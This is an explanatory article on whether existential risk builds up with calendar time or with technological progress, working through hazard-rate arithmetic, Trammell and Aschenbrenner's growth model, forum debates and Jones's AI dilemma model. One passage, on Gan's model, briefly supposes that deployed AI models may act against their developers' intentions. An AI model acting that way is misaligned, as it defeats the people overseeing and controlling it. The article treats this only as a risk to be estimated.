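# Does existential risk build up with calendar time or with technological progress?

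## What does it mean for risk to build up with time or with progress?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers worry about causes such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. They disagree about how slowing technological progress would affect the risk, and much of the disagreement comes from two views of how risk builds up.

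Risk builds up with time if the world faces ongoing dangers, because each year brings another chance of existential catastrophe. A society that takes a century to make inventions it could have made in fifty years then spends fifty extra years at risk. Risk builds up with progress if the danger comes from the inventions themselves. In that case, a year in which nobody builds anything new and dangerous adds very little risk, so taking a century to make the same inventions need not be more dangerous than taking fifty years.

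The dispute now has practical consequences because of AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). People who worry about standing dangers will ask what else could destroy civilisation before 2040, while those who worry about inventions will ask how the extra years would change conditions when superintelligence arrives.

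### Why hazards add and probabilities do not

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% in each of two decades. The total risk is 19%, not 20%, because a catastrophe in the second decade can only destroy a world that survived the first. The chance of surviving both decades is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Over ten such decades, multiplying the survival chances gives a total risk of about 65%, whereas adding the percentages would give 100%.

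Researchers get round this by working with the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Write it as $\lambda(t)$. Adding it up over time gives cumulative risk, $H$, and the probability of surviving to date $T$ follows from that:

$$H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{survival} = e^{-H}, \qquad \text{catastrophe} = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

The chance of surviving several periods is the product of the chances of surviving each one in turn. Writing that chance as $e^{-H}$ lets us add the hazards from each period to get $H$. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to $H = 0.12$ over a year. The probability of catastrophe in that year is then $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11%.

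$H$ is nearly equal to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small, but exceeds it by more and more as the risk grows, because $H$ has no upper limit. A 75% chance of catastrophe, for example, corresponds to an $H$ of about 1.39. A hazard rate can also exceed 1. In Gan's simulation it peaks at 1.20 a month, and a full month at that rate would carry a risk of about 70%.

This matters for arguments about delay, because the same years of exposure can lower the chance of survival by more or fewer percentage points depending on how much other risk the world faces. Adding 0.05 to $H$ always multiplies the chance of survival by about 0.95. That lowers it by nearly five percentage points in an otherwise safe world, but by little more than one point in a world that already faces a 75% risk. Comparing values of $H$ removes this dependence on the other risks.

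Under this formula, civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total $H$ over an unlimited future is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a paper on the economics of technological progress, centres its analysis on this condition. If the hazard rate stays above some fixed level forever, however low, catastrophe is eventually certain. At 0.01% a year, $H$ reaches 1 after ten thousand years and 10 after a hundred thousand, when the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000.

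### State risk and transition risk

A family that lives on a flood plain faces a state risk. Each winter brings another chance of a flood, so ten winters are more dangerous than five. A patient who needs an operation under general anaesthetic faces a transition risk. The danger comes from having the operation, and delaying it from spring to autumn does not by itself change the danger of the anaesthetic.

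The terms come from a discussion of technology strategy in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction, according to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. "Step risk" is another name for transition risk. The entry also cites an earlier mention in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, a talk by Beckstead (2013) on whether to prepare for particular challenges or to strengthen humanity's general capacity to meet them. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. Unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Bostrom's later work illustrates transition risk with an urn from which inventors draw balls that may turn out to be destructive.

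Whether people caused a danger is a separate question from whether its risk builds up with time. Nuclear arsenals are human-made, but their risk builds up for as long as governments keep them. The EA Forum entry therefore concludes too quickly that most of the total risk probably comes from transitions. It argues that natural dangers are mostly state risks, that human-made dangers are mostly step risks, and that human-made dangers make up most of the total, on the estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

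AI risk is also hard to classify. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk, a spike of danger during or just after a single event. Gan looks at the same period month by month and finds both kinds of risk. Training a stronger model is a step risk because nobody yet knows the model's properties. Once the model is in use, it poses a state risk because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. In his numerical scenario, Gan assumes rather than estimates that each kind makes up half of the danger at full speed. The label depends partly on the time scale, since a spike on a chart of centuries may be a plateau on a chart of months.

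The choice of label has consequences, as an early exchange over Bostrom's book shows. In *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group, Kenzi Amodei attributes much of Bostrom's opposition to fast progress in computer hardware to his judgement that the state risks of waiting without advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of building it. She doubts this because of the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about $10^{22}$ stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation that spread among them, so some stage between the birth of a star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that stage is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations like ours. A runaway AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers. More of the danger would then have to lie in the years before AI.

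This argument is fragile. Readers of the notes replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising anything, and that the known dangers before AI do not look deadly enough to be the filter, which suggests that the hard stage is in the past. A filter before AI could also be another invention rather than a state risk, and hurrying towards AI would not avoid an invention that has to come first.

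### Where speed enters the total

A short calculation shows exactly what pace does to each kind of risk. Let $A$ stand for the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a single number of this sort for the overall condition of the world, safeguards included, so a given level might combine widespread ability to engineer pathogens with good vaccines. Let $h(A)$ be the state hazard per year at that level, and $k(A)$ the transition hazard per unit of technology gained. If technology advances at speed $v$, the hazard rate is

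$$\lambda = h(A) + k(A)\,v.$$

Now follow the world from level $A_0$ to level $A_1$. A small advance $dA$ takes $dA/v$ years. Replacing time by technology in the sum gives

$$H = \int_{A_0}^{A_1} \frac{h(A)}{v}\,dA \;+\; \int_{A_0}^{A_1} k(A)\,dA.$$

Speed appears only in the state term. It cancels out of the transition term because doubling the speed doubles the transition hazard per year and halves the number of years. Gan derives this accounting identity for AI development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same change of variables for state hazard alone and use it to prove that faster progress along a fixed path of technology never raises total state risk.

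Suppose a stretch of technology has a total transition hazard of 0.05, spread evenly across it, and a state hazard of 0.1% a year. The state hazard is close to the overall hazard rate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for the present day, which they match to an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The 0.1% rate is a convention, not a measurement, so the table also shows a state hazard ten times lower.

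| State hazard per year | Years taken | State part of H | Transition part of H | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 13.9% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 5.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5.8% |

Doubling the time raises existential risk by more than four percentage points with the higher state hazard and by about half a point with the lower one. Two people could accept the identity and agree about how dangerous the inventions are, but still disagree sharply about delay because they estimate the state hazard differently.

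The annual hazard rate ranks the two worlds differently from the total. With the higher state hazard, the fast world runs a hazard of 0.2% a year, with 0.1% from its condition and 0.1% from its new inventions. The slow world runs only 0.15% a year, because it spreads the same inventions over twice as many years. Anyone who looks only at the yearly figure will conclude that slowing down made the world safer. After fifty years the slow world's running total is also lower, at 0.075 against 0.10, but it has made only half the technological progress. Delay looks better when the worlds are compared at the same date, but speed looks better when they are compared at the same level of technology, and many arguments about pace go wrong by switching between the two comparisons.

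The identity also assumes that the world eventually crosses the whole stretch. This is true of deceleration, which means passing through the same technologies more slowly, but not of stagnation, which means stopping at some level for good. A world that stops avoids the transition hazard of the levels it never reaches, but every year it still faces the state hazard of the level where it stopped. During a temporary pause, transition hazard ceases and state hazard continues, but the postponed steps still lie ahead.

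### What the identity leaves open

The identity assumes that the speed of progress doesn't affect how dangerous each step is, but rushed work might be more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting transition hazard grow with some power of speed. If it grows with the square of speed, taking a hundred years over the stretch in the example instead of fifty halves the transition part, from 0.05 to 0.025. Even with such a strong effect of speed, which path is safer depends on the state hazard. The slow path is safer at a state hazard of 0.01% a year, with a total risk of 3.4% against 5.4%, but more dangerous at 0.1% a year, with 11.8% against 9.5%.

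The identity also doesn't account for people learning to protect themselves while they wait. In the example with the higher state hazard, fifty extra years add 0.05 to $H$, as much as the entire transition hazard. If the extra time made only the new inventions safer, it would have to eliminate their danger to offset this increase. If it reduced both kinds of hazard in the same proportion, as safety research does in Gan's model, a one-third reduction would be enough. With the lower state hazard, waiting adds so little that a one-tenth cut in transition hazard alone offsets it. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

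The calculation stops when the world reaches $A_1$, but the fast world gets there in year 50 and still faces risk afterwards. If its state hazard stays at 0.1% a year, it will add another 0.05 by year 100, for a total of 0.15. The slow world has accumulated the same total by that date. Arriving early therefore lowers the fast world's total at year 100 only if the state hazard is lower after $A_1$ than before it. If the hazard is higher, the slow world will have accumulated less risk by then. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that total risk probably stops rising once superintelligence exists, because either the catastrophe has happened or the AI can prevent all the others. Anyone who doubts this has to compare the hazard rates before and after superintelligence.

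## If existing technologies are the danger, does slower progress add risk?

Suppose that inventing things is harmless and that all existential risk comes from living with existing inventions, such as nuclear arsenals or the means to engineer pathogens. Cumulative risk then consists only of the state term, which grows when the same progress takes longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from this case in the December 2024 version of their paper and sum the risk over an unlimited future. They conclude that a burst of faster progress never lowers a civilisation's chance of surviving permanently, and raises it whenever permanent survival is possible at all. The proof is short and sound, but it assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Without that assumption, the conclusion can fail completely.

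### Adding up risk by level instead of by date

In the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, $A$. The hazard $h(A)$ may rise or fall from one level to the next, but it is never zero. The model includes no government choices or safety budget, because whatever safeguards exist at a level count as part of that level. Technology always advances and has no upper limit, so the world passes through each level exactly once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, citing an estimate that the natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year.

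The earlier switch from dates to levels of technology works here too, now with no end point:

$$H = \int_0^\infty h(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{h(A)}{v(A)}\,dA.$$

Here $v(A)$ is the speed of progress as the world passes level $A$. Changing the speed changes only how long the world spends at each level, not the hazard there.

A temporary acceleration moves the world faster through a limited range of technology levels, after which progress continues at the old pace from the new level. It lowers only the contribution of the levels in that range. If progress runs at double speed for one year, the world makes two years' worth of progress and avoids one year at the present hazard. More generally, a year at $m$ times the usual speed lowers $H$ by about $(m-1)\,h(A)$. In the extreme case, a sudden leap forward, the skipped levels add nothing to $H$. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, leaping over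 ten years of progress lowers $H$ by 0.01, which adds at most about one percentage point to the chance of survival. In this model, a temporary acceleration therefore always reduces risk, but the reduction is modest unless the hazard is high or the acceleration is long.

### Why the faster world looks more dangerous

The result is easy to doubt because faster progress can make the next few decades more dangerous. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year at the present stage of technology, 0.2% a year at the next stage, and negligible after that. At the ordinary pace, each stage lasts 50 years. In a faster world, the present stage lasts 25 years and the next still lasts 50.

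| Year | H so far, ordinary pace | H so far, faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 75 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 100 and after | 0.150 | 0.125 |

Between years 25 and 50, the faster world has twice the yearly hazard of the ordinary one, and its cumulative hazard stays higher until about year 87. In year 75, speeding up would therefore look like a mistake. Yet the faster world ends with an 88% chance of survival, against 86% for the ordinary one. Both worlds face the same dangers, but the faster one reaches the dangerous stage earlier and spends 25 fewer years in the stage before it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "illusion of risky growth" in their slides.

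The theorem applies only if the world keeps its lead over its old schedule. If it speeds up now and later slows down until it is back on that schedule, total risk may rise or fall, because the world spends less time at some levels of technology and more at others. The same holds for a pause followed by a rush to catch up. Suppose the ordinary world spends 60 years in the first stage and then hurries through the second in 40. Its $H$ is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14, which is lower than the 0.15 it would have faced without the delay, because it made up the lost time in the second stage, where each year carries more risk. Forecasting the effect of a pause therefore requires estimating the pace of progress afterwards.

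### When catastrophe is certain anyway

The example assumed that the hazard eventually becomes negligible. If it stays at 0.2% a year forever, $H$ grows without limit and eventual catastrophe is certain at either pace. Speeding up for a while removes only a finite amount from $H$, so the total is still infinite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on whether the hazard falls fast enough for cumulative risk to be finite. If it does, a temporary acceleration improves the odds of lasting survival, and if it doesn't, those odds are zero regardless of any temporary change in pace. Speeding up therefore seems unable to lower the odds. They admit that this means accelerating in "blind hope", since nothing in the model explains why the hazard should ever fall. It might fall because richer societies buy more safety, but that explanation requires a different model.

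Faster progress can still be the worse choice for anyone who cares when the catastrophe comes. If the hazard rises to 0.2% and stays there, the world lasts 524 years on average at the ordinary pace and 512 at the faster pace, because faster progress brings the more dangerous stage sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in the slides that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology down.

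Benjamin Todd made a similar point years earlier. The paper began as a draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), which Aschenbrenner wrote alone and posted on the EA Forum in September 2019 under the username leopold. In the comments, Todd asked whether the expected number of lives mattered more than the chance of surviving indefinitely, since humanity might have tens of millions of years left even if extinction were inevitable. Aschenbrenner replied that a future in which humanity survives for a very long time is worth far more than one bound to end in catastrophe, though he wanted to think more about cases like Todd's. His reply is a claim about value, and the model's mathematics does not support it. A reader who thinks lasting safety very unlikely, or who discounts the far future, can accept the theorem and still prefer slower progress.

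A permanent acceleration, unlike a temporary one, can turn an infinite total hazard, summed over all future years, into a finite one. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today and halves each time the level of technology doubles. If technology grows every year by a fixed amount, equal to 2% of today's level, the annual hazard keeps falling but the total grows without limit. If technology grows by a compound 2% a year, the annual hazard also falls by about 2% a year, the total comes to 0.05, and civilisation has a 95% chance of surviving indefinitely.

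In theory, civilisation can be nearly safe if its total hazard is finite and is certain to end if the total is infinite, but that end may be very far off. With steady fixed gains, the total hazard $H$ reaches only 0.15 after a thousand years and 0.5 after a million, and civilisation has an even chance of lasting 52 million years. Natural catastrophes, which the model ignores, could easily come first. Whether the total is finite or infinite is therefore a poor guide to the danger over any period people can plan for.

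### Stopping for good

Stagnation is the extreme case of slowing down. If technology stops advancing, the yearly risk from existing technologies never goes away, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. This is true even if that risk is fairly low, and even if further progress could have prevented the catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the year 1924 to illustrate the danger of going backwards. The hazard rate may have been much lower then than now, but a shock that returned the world to its 1924 condition would mostly make people repeat the nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biological hazards of the past century. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

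At any constant hazard above zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the average wait is one divided by the hazard rate. A world that stagnated at 0.1% a year would last a thousand years on average, and one that stagnated at 0.01% would last ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a society stuck at a sufficiently primitive level could expect to last longer than one that grows quickly and settles at a higher constant hazard. Stagnation is therefore the worst choice for survival if continued progress leads to lasting safety, but stopping early may delay catastrophe for a long time if progress leads to a permanently dangerous world.

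In the abstract of a newer version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the result as a correction to economic models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Some readers have drawn much stronger conclusions. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter that recommended the paper to executives, concluded that where danger already exists a pause "merely increases exposure time". That confuses a temporary pause with a permanent one. At 0.1% a year, a two-year pause with no catching up afterwards adds 0.002 to $H$, or at most a fifth of a percentage point to the risk. The added risk is real, but almost anything useful people did with the two years could outweigh it.

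### When protection keeps its own calendar

The theorem covers only an acceleration that brings forward everything affecting the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with a small example how badly it can fail otherwise. They split the hazard into two factors, $A$ and $x$. The level of technology is $A$, and more of it always means more danger. The factor $x$ stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as the years go by, whatever happens to technology. The hazard rate is

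$$\lambda(t) = A\,x, \qquad A = (1+t)^k, \qquad x = (1+t)^{-2},$$

so that $\lambda = (1+t)^{k-2}$. A larger $k$ means faster technological progress, while protection improves on a fixed schedule. To get readable survival figures, multiply the hazard by 0.1. Cumulative risk up to time $T$ is then

$$H(T) = 0.1\int_0^T (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt.$$

With $k = 0.5$, this never exceeds 0.2, so civilisation has an 82% chance of surviving for good. With $k = 1.5$, it equals $0.2\,(\sqrt{1+T} - 1)$, which grows without limit, so the acceleration cuts the chance of lasting survival from 82% to zero.

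The hazard rate falls towards zero in the fast world too, from 0.1 at the start to 0.01 by time 99, but it falls too slowly to keep total $H$ finite. Milder accelerations also do harm. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases total $H$ from 0.2 to 1 and cuts survival to 37%. Stopping is the safest of these choices. With $k = 0$, technology never advances, total $H$ is 0.1, and survival is 90%. Stagnation was fatal in the earlier model because only new technology could lower the hazard, but here protection keeps improving without it.

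How protection develops therefore matters a great deal, and a society's past record may not reveal it. In the slow world with $k = 0.5$, the protection factor happens to equal $A^{-4}$ at every level of technology $A$. Suppose protection actually comes from technology. The slow world would then have the same hazard as before at every date and the same 82% chance of survival. But speeding technology up to $k = 1.5$ would now speed up protection too, lowering total $H$ to 0.029 and raising the chance of survival to 97%.

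| Time elapsed | Slow progress | Fast progress, protection follows the calendar | Fast progress, protection follows technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 85% | 45% | 97% |
| 99 | 84% | 17% | 97% |
| 399 | 83% | 2% | 97% |
| No limit | 82% | 0% | 97% |

People in the slow world could not tell from its history which of the two fast worlds an acceleration would produce, because they would need to know why they had been getting safer.

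Protection surely depends partly on technological progress and partly on calendar time. Tests for new diseases and vaccines against them come from the same laboratories as the means to engineer a pathogen, so faster progress in biology brings both sooner. A treaty between rival governments, or an inspectorate that has learned from its early mistakes, may take a certain number of years however good the technology is. The larger the share of safety that comes from sources like these, the less the theorem applies to a general acceleration of research.

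### Choosing what to speed up

Governments and funders usually support some fields of research and restrict others, rather than changing the pace of all research at once. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for slowing the technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that protect against it, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that, for pandemics, supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well lower the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

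The order in which technologies arrive matters more than the pace of progress. Suppose a technique for making deadly pathogens will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 20, and the hazard is 0.5% a year in between. The ten-year gap contributes 0.05 to $H$. If all research runs twice as fast, the technique arrives in year 5 and the defence in year 10, so the gap's contribution halves to 0.025, as the theorem implies. If only the technique arrives twice as fast, the gap grows to 15 years and contributes 0.075. If governments can delay the technique by ten years without delaying the defence, the gap disappears.

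It is hard to slow dangerous technologies without holding back the defence. Research on how viruses infect cells helps with both vaccines and weapons, so restricting it may delay the protection as much as the danger. Differential development also requires someone to judge in advance which technologies will turn out to protect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, is fairly hopeful about this. It suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close, and it interprets the mathematician John von Neumann as having thought something similar was feasible.

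Even a change of pace across the whole economy may have uneven effects. In the 2019 discussion, the commenter riceissa put two arguments of this kind to Aschenbrenner. Wei Dai had argued that a safe general AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and was receiving less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to build the safe one. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. If he is right, economic growth brings unsafe AI forward by more than safe AI.

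Another commenter, Alex HT, replied that safety depends on the resources people devote to it, not on the time available, and that a poor and reckless society would waste the extra years. This is a fair answer to the view that waiting itself reduces risk, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's point that the same added resources benefit safety work less than they benefit dangerous work. Alex HT acknowledged that the model doesn't cover such details.

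### Would a thousand-year halt be dangerous?

riceissa also tested the draft with a thought experiment. Suppose growth halted for a thousand years. In the model of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, the hazard rate would stay where it was and risk would pile up for the whole millennium. riceissa expected the hazard to drop close to zero instead, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. The opposite extreme seemed just as odd. If the world jumped to the end of growth in an instant, it would escape nearly all danger in the model, whereas riceissa expected such a jump to be very risky.

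riceissa compared the problem to the old question of whether to walk or run through the rain. In falling rain, a runner spends less time outside and gets less wet. If the drops hung motionless in the air, the runner would hit as many as the walker. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem is about falling rain, and a danger that comes with each invention, however fast the inventions arrive, is like the hanging drops.

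Alex HT asked whether riceissa's intuition about the halt came from thinking that existing technology was nearly harmless, or that people would keep making the world safer during the thousand years. riceissa chose the first and cited *The Precipice*, in which Ord puts the chance of a human-caused existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 19%. Removing unaligned AI and unforeseen dangers, and reducing the figure for engineered pandemics, leaves between 0.3% and 4%. Alex HT replied that even 1% a century would eventually end civilisation, and riceissa withdrew the phrase "near zero".

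Trammell, who had supervised the draft and later became its co-author, joined the exchange in May 2020. He agreed that the hazard at any moment depends partly on experiments that might go wrong, and that the model leaves this out. But he objected to using Ord's estimate as a measure of today's hazard, since most of that risk comes from developments that Ord expects later in the century. If the hazard is now 1% a century, Trammell guessed, most of it comes from existing conditions such as nuclear stockpiles and climate instability, and a halt would lower it to something like 0.8%. When riceissa asked where that number came from, Trammell said he had only been putting a figure on the word "most".

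He was right that a halt removes only the part of the present hazard that current research causes. But a halt also keeps the hazard from rising to the levels Ord fears, which was the stronger half of riceissa's case. At 0.8% a century, a stationary world would take about 26 centuries to build up the 19% risk that Ord sees in the next century. This advantage lasts only as long as the halt, because the postponed dangers would still lie ahead once growth resumed.

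The answer also depends heavily on the hazard rate, which nobody knows. At 0.8% a century, the risk over a thousand years is about 8%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper assumes a present hazard of 0.1% a year, roughly ten times the rate Trammell supposed in 2020. At 0.1% a year, the risk over a thousand years is 63%.

These calculations all hold the hazard constant, but it could fall if people used a halt to reduce risk. riceissa had passed over this possibility, though Alex HT had suggested that people might develop clean energy, say, or improve relations between the United States and China. If the production of ordinary goods stood still while work on safety continued, the hazard could decay to zero even in Aschenbrenner's model. Gan draws the same distinction for AI companies. In one kind of pause, a company uses all its computing power to serve customers and none for safety research.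 In another, it moves the computing power it had used to train stronger models to safety research. The models already in use remain a danger during both pauses, but that danger falls over time only in the pause with safety research.

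## If new inventions are the danger, does their pace matter?

The best-known metaphor for the danger of invention is the urn in Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Each new technology is a ball drawn from the urn. White balls are beneficial and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't deliberately forget an invention. Bostrom's bar for devastation is well below existential catastrophe (the death of 15% of the world's population would count), but the same reasoning applies to both.

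Suppose every draw has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation. After 100 draws the total risk is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. This total depends only on the number of draws, so a society that draws ten balls a year faces the same risk over 100 draws as one that draws one ball a year. Pace can matter only if drawing faster changes the risk of each draw, or if other dangers threaten civilisation while the draws are being made.

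### What happens after the draw

Black balls can create either transition risks or state risks. Bostrom considers a physics experiment that could unexpectedly destroy the world. That is a pure transition risk, because the danger ends with the experiment, whether or not the world survives. He also imagines a discovery in synthetic biology that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. This is a state risk that begins with the discovery, because the danger lasts for as long as people know the recipe and have no defence.

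How far the second case resembles the first depends on how quickly somebody would use the recipe. At a hazard of 0.5 a year, $H$ reaches 1 within two years, and a society without a defence ready has almost no time to find one. At 0.005 a year it has decades, and the sooner it finds a defence the better. Bostrom argues that to handle such discoveries in general, a society would need real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some scenarios must be in place before the discovery is made. He presents this as a reason for surveillance, to be weighed against the danger of tyranny.

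Knowledge alone may be harmless. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, points out that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage. A civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. On this view, the risk depends on what people produce rather than on what they know. The commentary calls this a speculative judgement. It is most plausible for technologies that need large factories, and much less so for dangerous recipes that one person could follow at home.

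Antidotes drawn from the urn protect people only once they are deployed, which weakens some people's argument that society should draw faster to get them sooner. If terraforming tools let a small group wreck a planet's atmosphere, for example, settlements on other planets would limit the damage, and faster progress would bring those settlements sooner. But an attacker needs to use a weapon only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere, and its price has to fall as the virus gets cheaper to make. Far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which helps, but even if scientists discovered the virus and the vaccine on the same day, the world would be exposed until factories had made enough vaccine and health services had delivered it.

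### When to stop playing

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) framed the same worry as an economic question. If nearly all new ideas raise living standards, but each has a tiny chance of killing a great many people, should society go on playing this "Russian roulette" forever, or should it eventually decide that it is rich enough? The risk in the model can be extinction or an ordinary danger that strikes each person separately, such as pollution or an unsafe road.

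The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. As people get richer, another 2% on their income adds less to their wellbeing, while the life they would lose becomes more valuable to them. Jones finds that under standard assumptions the best rate of growth may be far below the feasible rate, and in some cases zero. Jones's fuller model also lets inventors work on life-saving technologies. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* points out, growth in that model is less valuable than safety and competes with it for the same researchers, but it isn't bad in itself.

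Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the roulette model implies a hazard rate proportional to the growth rate of technology. The total risk therefore doesn't depend on how fast technology advances, and society can lower it only by stopping technological progress at an earlier point.

The case for stopping technological progress is less certain than Jones's result suggests. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more general model, society can also pay to make each step safer, and a permanent halt is then the best policy only under one exact combination of assumptions.

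### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones later applied the same reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which asks when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) describes the core of the model in its notes on a talk by Jones. Society chooses how intensively to use AI, which can be thought of as a number of years of use. More use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. The best choice maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the wellbeing survivors get from their consumption.

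Write $g$ for the growth rate while AI is running, $\lambda$ for the hazard rate over the same period and $T$ for the number of years. With consumption starting at 1, society maximises

$$e^{-\lambda T}\,u(e^{gT}),$$

where $u$ is the wellbeing, or utility, that people get from a given level of consumption. Running AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

$$g > \lambda\,L(c), \qquad L(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}.$$

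$L(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level $c$. The left side of the inequality is the proportional gain in consumption from one more year of AI, and the right side is the expected loss of life. Since $L$ rises as people get richer, the expected loss eventually outweighs the gain.

*What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes Jones's main example, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year and has a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. If utility is logarithmic, meaning each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for consumption more than 50 times as high.

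In these figures, $L$ starts at six. Logarithmic utility then gives $L = 6 + \ln c$. Society stops when $L$ reaches $g/\lambda = 10$, so $\ln c = 4$. This takes 40 years at 10% growth. $H$ is 0.4 by then, and the risk is 33%.

If wellbeing levels off faster, the answer changes completely. Economists describe this with a number, $\gamma$, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At $\gamma = 2$, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the doubling before it, and at $\gamma = 3$ it adds a quarter as much. The same calculation gives these results:

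| Utility | Years of AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of the start | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic ($\gamma = 1$) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

The logarithmic result is also very sensitive to the other inputs. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, $g/\lambda$ is 5, which is below the starting value of life, so society never turns the AI on. If the annual risk stays at 1% but a year of life starts out worth four years of consumption, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the world today, society runs the AI for 60 years and accepts a 45% risk. Nobody can say whether the annual risk is nearer 1% or 2%, so the 40-year result can't be read as a recommendation.

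Jones has also considered a one-time gamble in which AI either kills everyone at the outset or permanently raises growth to 10% a year. A society with logarithmic utility would again accept a risk of about a third, but at $\gamma$ of 2 or 3 the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. They would gain a great deal from living longer, so if the AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even a society with $\gamma = 3$ would accept a risk of about 25%.

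All these numbers measure how much danger people would accept in exchange for a better life. Someone who puts humanity's survival above all else would reject even the 2.4%. The numbers also don't show whether going slower would be safer, because society in Jones's model chooses only how long to run AI, not how fast. Suppose it could run the AI at half speed, with 5% growth. If the hazard also halves, to 0.5% a year, reaching the same consumption takes 80 years and $H$ is still 0.4. If the hazard stays at 1% a year, $H$ is 0.8, and the society with logarithmic utility would never start running the AI.

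Trammell and Aschenbrenner read Jones's model in the first way, with the hazard proportional to growth. This is the natural reading if the danger comes from each increase in capability. SIEPR quotes Jones suggesting a different link, that the world in which AI speeds up growth enormously may also be the one in which the existential risk is real ("maybe those two things go together"). Jones is talking there about how powerful the technology turns out to be, which leaves open what would happen if people developed a given technology more slowly.

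### When hurrying changes the odds

The power of speed that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use to allow for rushed work, written $\zeta$ (zeta), can also describe cases in which hurrying makes no difference or helps. If technology is measured in proportional steps, its speed is the growth rate $g$, and the hazard per year is $c\,g^{\zeta}$. The constant $c$ captures how dangerous the inventions at that stage are. A one-unit step, which multiplies technology by about 2.7, takes $1/g$ years, so the step adds

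$$\frac{c\,g^{\zeta}}{g} = c\,g^{\zeta-1}$$

to $H$. If $\zeta$ is below 1, the exponent is negative and acceleration lowers cumulative risk. If $\zeta$ is exactly 1, speed cancels out, as it does in the urn. If $\zeta$ is above 1, acceleration raises cumulative risk. The next table shows how doubling the speed changes a transition hazard that was 0.05 at the old speed.

| $\zeta$ | Change in hazard per year | $H$ for the same inventions at double speed |
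|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.035 |
| 1 | 2 times | 0.050 |
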